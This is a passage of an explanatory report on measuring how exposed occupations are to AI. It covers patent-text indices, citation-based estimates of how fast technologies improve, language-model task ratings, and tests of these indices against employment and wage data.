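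The measure can still show changes in direction. Before 1980, inventions mostly matched manual tasks, while later ones were relatively closer to cognitive tasks. Occupations that depend on dealing with people had low exposure throughout. Such an index could therefore show AI inventors shifting from images to text, but not whether they were progressing faster on either.

Researchers who want to add intensity can count patents, express the count as a share of all patents, or weight each patent by the citations it receives. The methods can disagree even about whether a line rises or falls, as in this invented continuation of the X-ray example:

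| Measure for the task | First year | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents that match | 1% | 1% | None |
| Number of patents that match | 100 | 500 | 5 times as high |
| Share of all 300,000, later 400,000, patents | 0.033% | 0.125% | 3.75 times as high |
| Citations that the matching patents have received so far | 2,000 | 1,000 | Half as high |

A raw count is the simplest remedy. In an earlier version of their study, Hötte and colleagues calculated the yearly growth of AI patenting as the change in the count from the previous year, divided by the previous year's count. But a count treats every patent as the same amount of progress. If companies began to split each invention into three patents, the count would triple even if the number of inventions stayed the same.

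Measuring AI patents as a share of all patents, as Hötte and colleagues also did, removes the effect of changes across the whole patent system, such as lower fees. But the share depends on the number of patents in other fields. A surge in battery patents would lower AI's share even if AI inventors filed as many patents as before.

Citation weights give more credit to patents that later inventors built on. In the example, the older patents have had ten more years to collect citations, so their total is higher even though there are fewer of them. The problem is worse for patents than for scientific papers because patents gather citations much more slowly, which makes important ones harder to recognize early (Mariani, Medo and Lafond, 2018, *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*). Mariani and colleagues identified important patents sooner with a measure that adjusts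 for a patent's age than with a plain citation count. Researchers can also count only the citations a patent receives in its first three years, but then the newest point in the series is always at least three years old.

Hampole's scores for individual firms combine direction and intensity. Liu and colleagues measured intensity only for industries. They took the log of the number of patents matched to an industry in one twenty-year period and subtracted the log for the previous period. An industry that goes from 200 patents to 300 gets the same score, 0.41, as one that goes from 20,000 to 30,000. This matters because their matching program persistently assigned far more patents to some industries, such as miscellaneous manufacturing, than to others. They consider changes in intensity for specific tasks "quite challenging" to identify from patents.

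### Delay and secrecy

Because patent applications usually stay unpublished for eighteen months, the latest part of a series by filing date is incomplete. Suppose inventors file 1,000 AI patent applications a year, spread evenly, and patent offices publish each one after exactly eighteen months. A researcher who counted them at the end of 2026 would find 1,000 for 2024, 500 for 2025 and none for 2026, which would wrongly suggest that AI invention had collapsed. A Royal Society report counts AI-related inventions by year of first filing and warns that its figures for 2021 to 2023 are incomplete for this reason.

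Patent counts by filing date appear to collapse in the most recent years because many applications haven't been published yet. Researchers can leave out the last two or three years, or date each patent by its publication. With publication dates, each point describes work from at least a year and a half earlier, and grant dates add the time that examiners need. Researchers can also scale up the recent counts, for example by doubling a year for which half the applications have normally appeared by now, but this fails if the usual delay changes. US applicants who don't seek protection abroad can also ask the patent office not to publish an application before it grants a patent, so some inventions appear late and rejected ones may never appear.

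Companies can also keep an invention secret or publish it as a paper. Patents work best when an owner can tell that a competitor has copied the invention. A better way to prepare training data leaves little trace in a finished chatbot, so its owner would struggle to prove copying and has good reason to keep the method secret. Papers can make an idea public long before a patent does. Google's researchers described the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, in a mid-2017 paper, and Google also patented it. If Google applied at about the same time, the patent office would have published the application in late 2018, more than a year after other researchers could start building on the idea. Backpropagation, the basic method for training neural networks, was never patented.

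If companies always patented the same fraction of their inventions, secrecy would lower the whole series without changing its slope. A change in that fraction is a bigger problem. Page and Heston suggested that large technology companies may have chosen to publish less of their AI research. If the companies also patented less for the same reason, the series would flatten even as research expanded.

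### Law and company strategy

Changes in the law can also affect the trend. In 2014 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer isn't enough to make it patentable, and software patents became harder to get. In 2019 the US patent office gave its examiners new guidance that made it easier for applicants to show that an invention was more than an abstract idea. A count of US software patents across these years reflects both legal changes as well as any progress in the technology.

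A single company's filing policy can also shift the series, because a few firms own a large share of all AI patents. Hötte and colleagues found this concentration under all four of their definitions of an AI patent. If a firm that files a tenth of the patents halved its filings, the total would fall by 5% even if its research continued as before.

The leading patent owners in the data, such as IBM, are large companies that have patented for many years. The data end in 2019, two years before Anthropic started. A company can therefore become a leading AI developer before it has had time to affect a patent series much. An older company with a large patent department can also keep the series rising after its models have fallen behind.

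### Changes in language and in job descriptions

Inventors' vocabulary also changes over the decades, which affects both word counts and embeddings. A researcher who uses a list of AI terms has to keep updating it, as Lightcast does with its list of AI skills. With embeddings, patents and job descriptions may seem to grow closer only because both have adopted the same general technical terms.

Liu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting each year's average similarity across all patent-task pairs from each pair's similarity that year. If the average rises from 0.30 in 1950 to 0.36 in 1990, a pair with a similarity of 0.50 in 1950 and a pair with 0.56 in 1990 both score 0.20.

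The correction can't separate a change in language from a change in technology. If inventors actually shifted from industrial materials to office work, the average similarity between patents and tasks might rise as a result, and the subtraction would remove this rise too. Liu and colleagues consider language change less of a problem for comparing occupations within one period, which is their main use of the scores.

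Job descriptions also change. Lund and colleagues point out that in O\*NET's twelve quarterly updates since 2023, its staff re-rated some tasks, dropped others and added new ones. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, 8 of which match an AI patent, giving it a score of 0.40. If O\*NET drops four of the unmatched tasks, the score rises to 0.50 even with no new patents.

One solution is to keep the same edition of O\*NET throughout, but its task descriptions gradually become outdated. Another is to score the changeover year with both editions and link the results, as statistical agencies do when they change the basket of goods in a price index. In the example, the researcher would multiply all scores from the new edition by 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8 to continue the old series.

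Liu and colleagues instead had a language model generate new tasks for each decade. This keeps the descriptions close to the jobs of the time, but a change in an occupation's exposure can come from new inventions, changes in the work, or differences in how the model described the work.

### Estimating speed from patent citations

Another group of researchers has tried to estimate from patents how fast a technology improves, and has checked the estimates against measured performance. The work grew out of a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years:

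performance after t years = starting performance × e^(k × t)

Here k is the technology's improvement rate. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published 398 performance measurements, using one metric for each technology. The metric is transistors per chip for processors, bushels per acre for hybrid corn and base pairs per dollar for genome sequencing. They plotted the record-breaking values on a logarithmic scale and took the slope of the best-fitting line as k. For processors the slope was 0.363, or about 44% more transistors per chip each year, which doubles the number every 1.9 years. Corn was the slowest, at 0.012, and optical telecommunications the fastest, at 0.651.

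Most technologies lack such a long record of measurements, so the researchers looked for features of patents that could predict k. An earlier study of 28 technologies, which MIT News covered in 2015, used the average number of citations a technology's patents had received and the patents' average publication date. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) compared several predictors and found that the most reliable was the centrality of the patents that a technology's patents cite.

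Centrality here is the number of citation chains that run through a patent. Suppose a patent cites two older patents, three newer patents cite it, and none of these others has further links. Then 2 × 3 = 6 chains run from an older patent through this one to a newer one. On this simplified count, a patent that also receives three citations but cites nothing has no chains running through it. The measure therefore favors inventions that draw on many earlier ones and contribute to many later ones.

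Patents in some fields cite more than others, and inventors tend to cite patents in their own field. To adjust for this, Triulzi and colleagues shuffled the citations at random 1,000 times, preserving the number of citations between each combination of field and year, and measured how far each patent's real centrality exceeded its centrality in the shuffled versions. They then ranked the results from 0 to 1 among patents of the same year. Because new patents haven't had time to collect citations, they gave each patent the average centrality of the patents it cites. This value is available as soon as the patent is, without the long wait that citation-weighted counts require.

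Fitting these averages to the measured rates gave, before a further statistical correction:

predicted k = e^(6.22 × average centrality − 4.97)

A technology with an average centrality of 0.5 would have a predicted k of 0.16, and one with 0.6 would have 0.29. Each additional 0.1 raises the prediction by 86%, so small errors in centrality matter a good deal for fast-moving technologies.

According to Triulzi and colleagues, centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. They also tested it by fitting the formula to a random half of the technologies and predicting the rest, and repeated this for different years and different random halves. Among the predictions that Triulzi and Magee list, 21 of 30 are within a factor of two of the measured rate. Some of the others are far off:

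| Technology | Measured k | Predicted k |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Wireless telecommunications | 0.504 | 0.425 |
| Processors | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |

Some of the misses may come from errors in the measured rates, since the record for genome sequencing has only seven data points. The miss for electronic computation is more worrying for anyone interested in AI. The patents implied that computations per second doubled about every eight months, while the measured doubling time was just over two years.

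*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) applied the method to 1,757 technologies. These cover 97% of the US patent system, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, while the 30 measured technologies cover less than 15%. In the published version, the predicted rates run from 2% a year for mechanical skin treatments, such as hair removal, to 216% for systems that exchange information dynamically over several channels. More than 80% of the technologies improve by less than 25% a year. Most of those predicted to improve faster than computer chips are based on software and algorithms.

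The high predicted rates for software fit the rapid progress of AI, but the researchers had little data to check them against. Singh told MIT News that long performance records rarely exist for software. None of the 30 measured technologies is an AI method, and AI has no single measure like transistors per chip, because a system can improve in accuracy, speed, cost or the range of things it can do. The predictions are therefore highest where there is the least evidence for the method. The closest measured field, electronic computation, had the largest overestimate in absolute terms.

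The study's other main result was that the number of patents in a technology was not a strong indicator of how fast it improved. A field with many patents can consist of minor variations on old inventions, and a small field can combine advances from many others. This weakens the case for using a count as the missing measure of intensity. A count measures how many inventions people thought worth patenting, which may be useful, but a field whose count doubles need not be improving faster.

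Each of these rates is also a single number for a technology's typical pace over decades, and the formula assumes that pace is constant. Researchers could recalculate the rate each year from the patents available at the time, much as Triulzi and colleagues did in their tests. But Triulzi and colleagues rank centrality among patents of the same year, so if every technology sped up together, the average rank would stay at 0.5 and the predicted rates would not rise. The yearly rates could still reflect a change in AI's position relative to other technologies, but only gradually if the calculation included decades of older patents.

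The rates also do not refer to tasks. A researcher could connect the two by matching patents to a task and averaging the predicted rates of the technologies those patents belong to. This would add a measure of speed that the matching lacks, but it would also combine the errors of both methods.

### Rating the same tasks at successive stages of AI

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, base their index on judgements rather than patents, as Eloundou and colleagues do, but its scores change as AI advances. They divide recent AI into four stages: earlier machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) and AI agents. They ask language models how much of each task AI could do at each stage.

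Dominski and colleagues started with 19,281 O\*NET tasks, many of which combine different kinds of work. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes gathering documents, calculating taxable income, talking to the client and authorizing the return. The researchers had a language model split the tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate each one's share of the task's time. They kept this list fixed for all four stages, so revisions to O\*NET can't affect the series.

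For each subtask and stage, three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated how much time AI could save, whether AI could complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person would keep an advantage, for instance because the work requires physical presence or legal authority. Averaging over the subtasks, weighted by time, gives three numbers from 0 to 100 for each task:

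exposure of a task at a stage = (time saved + share AI could complete + (100 − share where people keep an advantage)) ÷ 3

Suppose chatbots could save 40% of the time on a task and complete 20% of it alone, while people keep an advantage on half of it. The task's exposure is the average of 40, 20 and the 50% where people have no advantage, or about 37. If agents could save 60% of the time and complete 60% of the task alone, with people ahead on 40%, the exposure would rise to 60. Dominski and colleagues average the three models' scores for each task, then average across an occupation's tasks, giving more weight to tasks that more of its workers report doing.

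Each new stage has two dates: when a leading company first released a widely available system of that kind, and when people started to use it widely at work.

| Stage | First release | Wide use at work | Average exposure of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier machine learning | | | 12 |
| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 36 |
| AI agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 45 |

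The share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8% with chatbots to 41% with agents. No cut-off fixes the average, so this index can show intensity as well as direction. Computer programmers gained the most between the first and last stages, 65 points, and a group of food service workers that includes cafeteria attendants gained the least, 9 points. Dishwashers also gained 9 points. Because chatbots and agents don't wash dishes, part of that gain may reflect side tasks such as record-keeping, and part may reflect a tendency of the models to score any later stage higher.

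Models can differ widely in how much exposure they find with the same rubric, as the replication that Lund and colleagues cite showed. If each year's scores came from that year's best model, a rise could mean that AI had improved or that the new model tended to give higher scores. If the same raters score every stage, any such tendency largely cancels out when a researcher compares stages.

Differences between the models don't cancel completely. The three models' exposure scores for occupations had correlations above 0.9, but the models differed on how much each stage added. OpenAI's model gave the highest average for earlier machine learning and the lowest for agents, and Anthropic's did the reverse, so a series based on Anthropic's model alone would rise more steeply.

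All three models are also recent, and they rated each past stage from a written description, so their scores for 2023 are judgements in hindsight about what chatbots could do then. Nobody tested the old systems on the subtasks. The models rated time saved and completion twice, once considering the technology alone and once with economic, regulatory and organizational constraints in mind. Dominski and colleagues used the more conservative answer, which keeps the scores realistic but means that a change in regulation could in principle alter a score they describe as a measure of capability.

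The apparent pace of progress depends on how the stages are dated. Average exposure rose by 9 points from chatbots to reasoning models and by another 9 from reasoning models to agents. These steps took 22 and 12 months by the dates of wide use, but 22 and 8 months by the release dates, which makes the acceleration look sharper. The index stays flat between dates, even though companies release better models every few months. The number of stages is also a choice, and an earlier version of the index had five.

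Dominski and colleagues compared the index with a survey that asked workers whether they use generative AI at work. Across 141 occupations, scores for earlier machine learning had no correlation with reported use (−0.01), while scores for reasoning models and for agents each had a correlation of 0.57. Changes in exposure correlated more strongly with use, at 0.71 for the rise from the first stage to the last and 0.77 for the step from chatbots to reasoning models. Two older indices, from Felten and colleagues and Eloundou and colleagues, reached 0.70 and 0.73 without any updating. Re-scoring therefore adds little information about which occupations use AI. Its main advantage is that the scores can rise as AI improves.

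## Testing an index against past technologies, jobs and wages

The oldest way to validate an exposure index is to apply it to a technology whose effects are already known. When machines took over window-glass blowing, for example, the wages of glass blowers and gatherers fell by 40%, and several skilled trades disappeared. The method of Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues correctly places glassworks operatives among the occupations closest to the machine's patent. Because a single case can be chosen for its success, researchers also check whether exposed occupations in general changed differently from the rest.

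### Robots and software, 1980 to 2010

Webb ran this test on industrial robots and conventional software before he applied his method to AI. He used US census data to measure how employment and wages changed between 1980 and 2010 for each occupation in each industry, such as welders in car manufacturing. He compared occupations within the same industry, controlling for education, pay and how easily companies could move the work abroad.

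The table gives his estimates of the difference between occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. The ranges reflect different sets of controls.

| Technology | Share of the industry's employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 9% to 18% lower | 8% to 14% lower |
| Software | 7% to 11% lower | 2% to 6% lower |

For robots, if the less exposed occupation ended the period with 10% of its industry's jobs, the more exposed one would have ended with 8.2% to 9.1%. These are shares, so the number of workers in the more exposed occupation could still have risen if the industry grew.

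Webb warned that these are not causal estimates. The occupations most exposed to robots were low-skilled manual jobs, which declined after 1980 for several reasons, including competition from imports and weaker unions. His controls account for only some of these factors. The test also compares one score with one thirty-year change, so it can't show whether the patents came before the job losses or how long before.

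Fossen, Samaan and Sorgner later used Webb's scores to study the wage changes of individual US workers from 2011 to 2021, in one of the few tests of a patent-text index on AI itself. Exposure to robots and software was again associated with falling wages, but exposure to AI was associated with rising wages. If falling wages are the sign of a valid index, Webb's method works for robots and software but fails for AI.

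### Why exposed jobs can grow or shrink

Webb's model allows for both results. It treats an occupation as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, workers lose that part of the job. But the occupation's output also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Employment falls if the first effect is larger and rises if the second is.

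A simplified calculation shows how much depends on demand. Suppose a free machine takes over a share s of the labor in each unit of output, wages stay the same, and the price falls in line with labor costs. Let e be the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Then

employment afterwards ÷ employment before = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

If the machine does a fifth of the work and e is 0.5, employment falls by 11%. Employment doesn't change if e is 1 and rises by 25% if e is 2. The technology and its match with the occupation's tasks are the same in all three cases. An index computed from patents and task descriptions contains no information about e, so it can't predict which case will occur.

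### A century and a half of patents

Liu and colleagues used every kind of patent instead of relying on two technologies. They compared each census occupation's employment growth over ten- or twenty-year periods, starting in 1850, with its exposure to the patents issued in the same period. They measured both the mean exposure of an occupation's tasks and how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks.

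Over a decade, occupations with mean exposure one standard deviation higher grew 11 to 13 percentage points less than others with the same concentration. Occupations with concentration one standard deviation higher grew 6 to 7 points more. These results fit the theory behind the two measures and what Hampole and colleagues found for AI within firms.

The pattern is clear across thousands of observations but is a poor guide to any one occupation. Employment growth over a decade has a standard deviation of about 75%, and exposure and the controls together account for only about 2% to 5% of the variation between occupations.

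The evidence on concentration is also less robust than the evidence on the mean. When Liu and colleagues controlled for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation involved at the start, the estimate for the mean shrank modestly, but the estimate for concentration fell sharply and became imprecise. The concentration estimate may therefore partly reflect differences between broad kinds of work.

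Cause and effect could also run the other way. Inventors may aim at jobs where workers are becoming scarce or expensive, and employment in those jobs might have changed even without the inventions. Liu and colleagues addressed this with an instrument, a source of variation in patenting that should be unrelated to the affected workers.

The researchers used breakthroughs in other fields to predict each occupation's exposure. They first estimated the number of patents in each technical class from breakthroughs in other classes five to twenty years earlier. Advances in information storage, for instance, led to more computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s. The researchers then used the previous decade's patents to see which tasks each class tended to match. Combining the two gives the exposure an occupation would have had if invention had simply followed earlier breakthroughs elsewhere. Employment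 fell by about as much with this predicted exposure as with actual exposure, so inventors' choice of targets probably doesn't explain the result.

The instrument assumes that the earlier breakthroughs were unrelated to conditions in the jobs affected later, which nobody can check fully. It also relies on the same comparison of patents with tasks, so it offers no independent evidence that the matches are right.

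Exposure had no clear relationship with employment between 1880 and 1920, during the Second Industrial Revolution. Liu and colleagues suggest that the technology may have complemented workers more, that immigration and the reorganization of factories outweighed its effects, and that the census classified occupations inconsistently. Errors in the model-written task lists could also explain the result, and results for the early period were somewhat weaker when the researchers had other language models write the lists. They used only data from 1910 on for most of their later analysis.

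The most important result for AI is that exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment from 1910 to 1970 but falling employment from 1960 to 2020. Liu and colleagues infer that office technology at first complemented cognitive work and that computers later replaced some of it. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with falling employment throughout the twentieth century. Exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear relationship with employment in either period.

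A researcher in 1960 who had calibrated such an index on the previous fifty years would therefore have predicted growth for the occupations that computers were about to shrink. Researchers who use past automation to forecast the effects of AI take a similar risk. Webb assumed that the historical pattern of replacement would continue and predicted that AI would narrow the gap between high and low wages. Liu and colleagues predict that AI will favor jobs that pay less, require less education and employ more men. They based AI's exposure scores for this forecast on assumptions rather than patents. They assumed that AI can replace workers in cognitive tasks that need less than a year of preparation, and half-replace them in tasks that need one to five years. As a check, they replaced these assumptions with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

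### Payrolls since ChatGPT

Most studies of jobs and current AI also rely on judgement-based scores, so they are at best indirect tests of patent-text indices. The best-known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), was first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms through June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by the β score of Eloundou and colleagues.

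The paper found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in its sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed group grew about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 81% (0.89 ÷ 1.10) of what it would have been had it kept pace with the other three, which is the 19% gap the paper reports. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

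The 19% is the gap in young workers' employment between exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost jobs, or failed to find them, because of AI. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a home health aide instead, exposed employment falls by one and less exposed employment rises by one. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers and five move from the exposed group to the less exposed one. The gap is then 1 − 95/105, or 9.5%, although total employment hasn't changed.

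Brynjolfsson and colleagues have also changed their main measure of the gap. In the November 2025 version they led with a 16% decline after allowing for shocks to individual firms. In the update they lead with the simple comparison, partly because it needs no modeling choices, and they report that the firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to details of the method. The simple gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. They also stated in the earlier version that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment before language models spread, but they now acknowledge that more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times, especially around the pandemic.

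Some of the evidence does point to AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It is concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's records, people use Claude mainly to automate tasks rather than to assist their own work, a difference that interest rates wouldn't obviously produce. However, the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

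The age pattern also differs from the historical one. In Liu and colleagues' data, exposure to new technology reduced the number of young people entering an occupation, but it also hurt older workers already there. Without adjusting for concentration, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 11 points less growth over a decade among workers aged 46 to 65, and about 2 points less, too small to distinguish from zero, among those who started the decade aged 16 to 25. The contrast is much weaker with that adjustment. AI may differ from earlier technologies in replacing what people learn from books before what they learn on the job, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest. But three and a half years is a short period, and a weak market for new graduates could produce the same pattern.

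### Trouble before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that the timing is wrong for AI to be the main cause of the deterioration. They combined monthly unemployment insurance claims with employment figures to estimate the risk of unemployment for 22 broad occupational groups in each state from 2015 to October 2025. They scored each group's AI exposure by averaging the measure by Eloundou and colleagues over its occupations, which gave scores from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computer and mathematical jobs.

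Workers in exposed groups normally have a much lower risk of unemployment. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The risk for the most exposed groups stabilized after the release instead of rising faster. Frank and colleagues concluded that GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant that became publicly available in June 2022, could not explain the early rise, because the risk rose similarly in office support, engineering and legal jobs.

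The most telling check by Frank and colleagues accounts for interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. In a statistical model without interest rates, AI exposure has a large effect after ChatGPT's release. When the researchers let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure, the effect of ChatGPT's release was no longer statistically significant and explained almost none of the variation. Occupations with high AI exposure scores also appear to do worse when borrowing becomes expensive.

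This doesn't refute the payroll study, because unemployment claims mostly record people who have lost a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring of young workers, and graduates who aren't hired usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also analyzed about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that graduates from 2021 onward entered the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that the drop again began before ChatGPT. Recent graduates also entered well-paid jobs at lower rates, so the shortfall was not specific to exposed jobs. A weak market for graduates explains this more easily than AI does.

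Frank and colleagues see the gradual widening of the payroll gap as consistent with a cause that predates ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later decline is new. An earlier cause could explain the start of the decline without explaining why the gap was still growing in mid-2026. Companies were using far better AI systems by then than in 2022, so the later growth is stronger evidence for an effect of AI than the initial decline.

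### Studies that find no clear effect

Other researchers have found little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey for June to August 2026, when they expected the effects of AI to be easiest to detect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. These comparisons don't use an exposure score. They also compared occupations by AI exposure and by the availability of remote work, and found some evidence that unemployment rose with remote work.

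The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews several studies, including one by Lambert and Schindler that found fewer junior hires in AI-exposed jobs. That decline could be because those jobs are suited to remote work. However, the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after controlling for remote work, so the studies conflict on this point. Yale's Budget Lab found little relationship between exposure and total employment.

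Evidence on firms' use of AI could separate its effect from these other causes, but that evidence is also mixed. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern as the payroll study, but employment changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether they encouraged staff to use AI. If AI caused the decline, the decline should have been larger at firms that encouraged AI use, unless staff at other firms used it just as much.

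A null result is also weaker evidence when the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford sample. If the number of these workers in the exposed groups fell by a tenth, total employment would fall by less than 1%, and ordinary yearly fluctuations could easily hide that.

### What a fit with jobs and wages can show

Testing an index against employment or wages tests two claims at once, that the index identifies the tasks a technology can do and that employers adopt the technology for those tasks and need fewer or cheaper workers as a result. If the test fails, either claim could be wrong. An index might rank AI's capabilities perfectly and still show no relationship with jobs because companies adopt slowly or because cheaper output raises demand.

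An index can also pass a test without measuring AI, as the interest-rate result shows. An index based only on how much of a job takes place at a desk would contain no information about AI, but it would have predicted much of the rise in unemployment risk in 2022. Patent-text indices carry a similar risk, because the jobs that share technical vocabulary with almost any patent also have their own employment trends.

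The test is even harder to fail because researchers can interpret a fall in wages as replacement and a rise as help for workers, so almost any relationship seems to support the index. A prediction made from theory beforehand, such as Liu and colleagues' about concentration, is a stricter test because the data could contradict it. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for their index than the fall in employment alone, although it weakens when they control for the kind of work.

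Finer comparisons also help. Hampole and colleagues, for example, compare tasks within a single job, and interest rates would affect the job as a whole. Researchers could also run the test on years before the technology existed, when a valid index should show no effect, or check whether scores built from unrelated patents predict wages equally well.

Even a test that passed all these checks would be a poor guide to lead time, which for measuring AI progress means the delay between a patent and a working system. Liu and colleagues found that the relationship between exposure and employment grew for about five decades after the patents appeared. Employment, like job postings, responds late, so the delay between a patent and a lost job includes years in which the technology already worked. No employment or wage series records when the technology first worked.

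## Testing an index against what AI systems can do and are used for

Jobs and wages respond late to AI and change for many other reasons, so researchers also compare exposure indices with evidence about AI itself. The easiest comparison is with another index, but two indices can agree and both be wrong. Records of what people do with AI are stronger evidence. Graded tests of AI systems on real work are stronger still, though they cover far fewer occupations.

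### Agreement with other indices

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three widely used scores across 773 occupations: AIOE, the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and Webb's patent score. Rai also measured how much cognitive ability each occupation needs, with an index that contains no information about AI.

| Correlation with | AIOE | Eloundou score | Webb's patent score |
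|---|---|---|---|
| AIOE | | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Eloundou score | 0.86 | | −0.03 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

AIOE and the Eloundou score rank occupations in much the same way, and both follow cognitive ability closely. Their correlations with manual ability are −0.91 and −0.83. Rai concludes that both scores largely relabel how cognitive a job is. A single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in the AI applications behind AIOE, so the separate ratings for translation, image recognition and the other applications add little. This is consistent with how little AIOE scores changed when Felten and colleagues counted only language modeling.

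Rai's figures suggest that the two scores share something besides cognitive ability. If cognitive ability were all they had in common, their correlation would be about 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.60, well below 0.86. The same calculation with manual ability gives 0.76, still below 0.86. Language models also do mostly cognitive work, so a good index of what they can do should correlate somewhat with cognitive ability.

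Webb's score barely follows cognitive ability, but its near-zero correlation with the other scores is hard to interpret. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of 0.31 between Webb's score and Felten's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because with this many occupations the 95% interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.38 around Schaal's figure and −0.04 to 0.10 around Rai's.

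Differences in the data are more likely to be responsible. Schaal compared 681 occupations, after merging some of O\*NET's detailed ones into broader official categories, and used a version of Webb's score that runs from 0 to 100. Multiplying every score by a constant wouldn't change a correlation, but replacing scores with percentile ranks could. Webb's original scores run from 0 to 1.49 with an average of 0.42, so a few occupations score far above the rest and have an outsized influence on the correlation, which converting the scores to ranks would reduce. Only recomputing both figures from the same files could settle this. Even at the higher figure, each score would account for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

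In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) plotted seven exposure measures against one another and saw very little correspondence between Webb's and the newer ones, which fits Rai's figure better. Webb's score ranks wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians highest, while an automation score from Eloundou and colleagues ranks telephone operators and telemarketers highest. Steele and Cruz suggest that inventors tend to patent AI that comes with hardware, such as robots and scientific instruments, while products built on top of a language model are hard to patent.

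On a favorable reading, the patent score captures a part of AI that the other scores neglect. People who rate jobs with a chatbot in mind may overlook AI that monitors a treatment plant or finds a fault in a lab sample. Radiology supports this reading because the field has over a thousand approved AI devices, though a chatbot alone does little for radiologists. Rai also found that the modest association between Webb's score and wages persists after controlling for cognitive ability, while the associations for AIOE and the Eloundou score change sign.

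On the unfavorable reading, Webb's patent score contains little information about current AI. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations agency for labor, concludes that patent measures track innovation rather than adoption, and cover narrow areas of technology rather than the generative AI now changing work. The score may not have been better than other indices even when its patents were new. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Acemoglu and colleagues of US job postings from 2010 to 2018, in which AIOE was somewhat better than Webb's score at predicting which firms would advertise more AI jobs.

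Disagreement with the other indices doesn't show which of these readings is right. A list of random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero with AIOE and the Eloundou score, and controlling for cognitive ability wouldn't change that. Webb's score is clearly better than random numbers at identifying jobs that involve monitoring and measurement, but finding out whether AI does those jobs' tasks well requires testing AI systems.

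### Scores that depend on the rater

Close agreement between judgement-based indices is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends partly on the choice of judge. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) found a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure between newer models using the Eloundou rubric, and agreement as low as 57%.

*Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Northwestern University's account of the study, reports that the exposed share of the average job's tasks ranges from 14% to 51%, depending on the rater. The share of occupations at high risk ranges from 3% to 51%. For example, Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranks them much lower.

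These differences affect conclusions about jobs. Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of AI exposure on county-level outcomes, changing only the model that rated the tasks. One model's ratings produced a statistically significant negative effect, and another's produced a positive effect too small to distinguish from zero.

According to Lund and colleagues, the raters agree most on purely physical or linguistic work and least on supervisors and jobs that combine thinking with physical tasks. This helps explain why indices can correlate highly across all occupations and still be unreliable for a particular one. Almost any rater ranks an editor above a roofer, and hundreds of easy comparisons like that raise the overall correlation.

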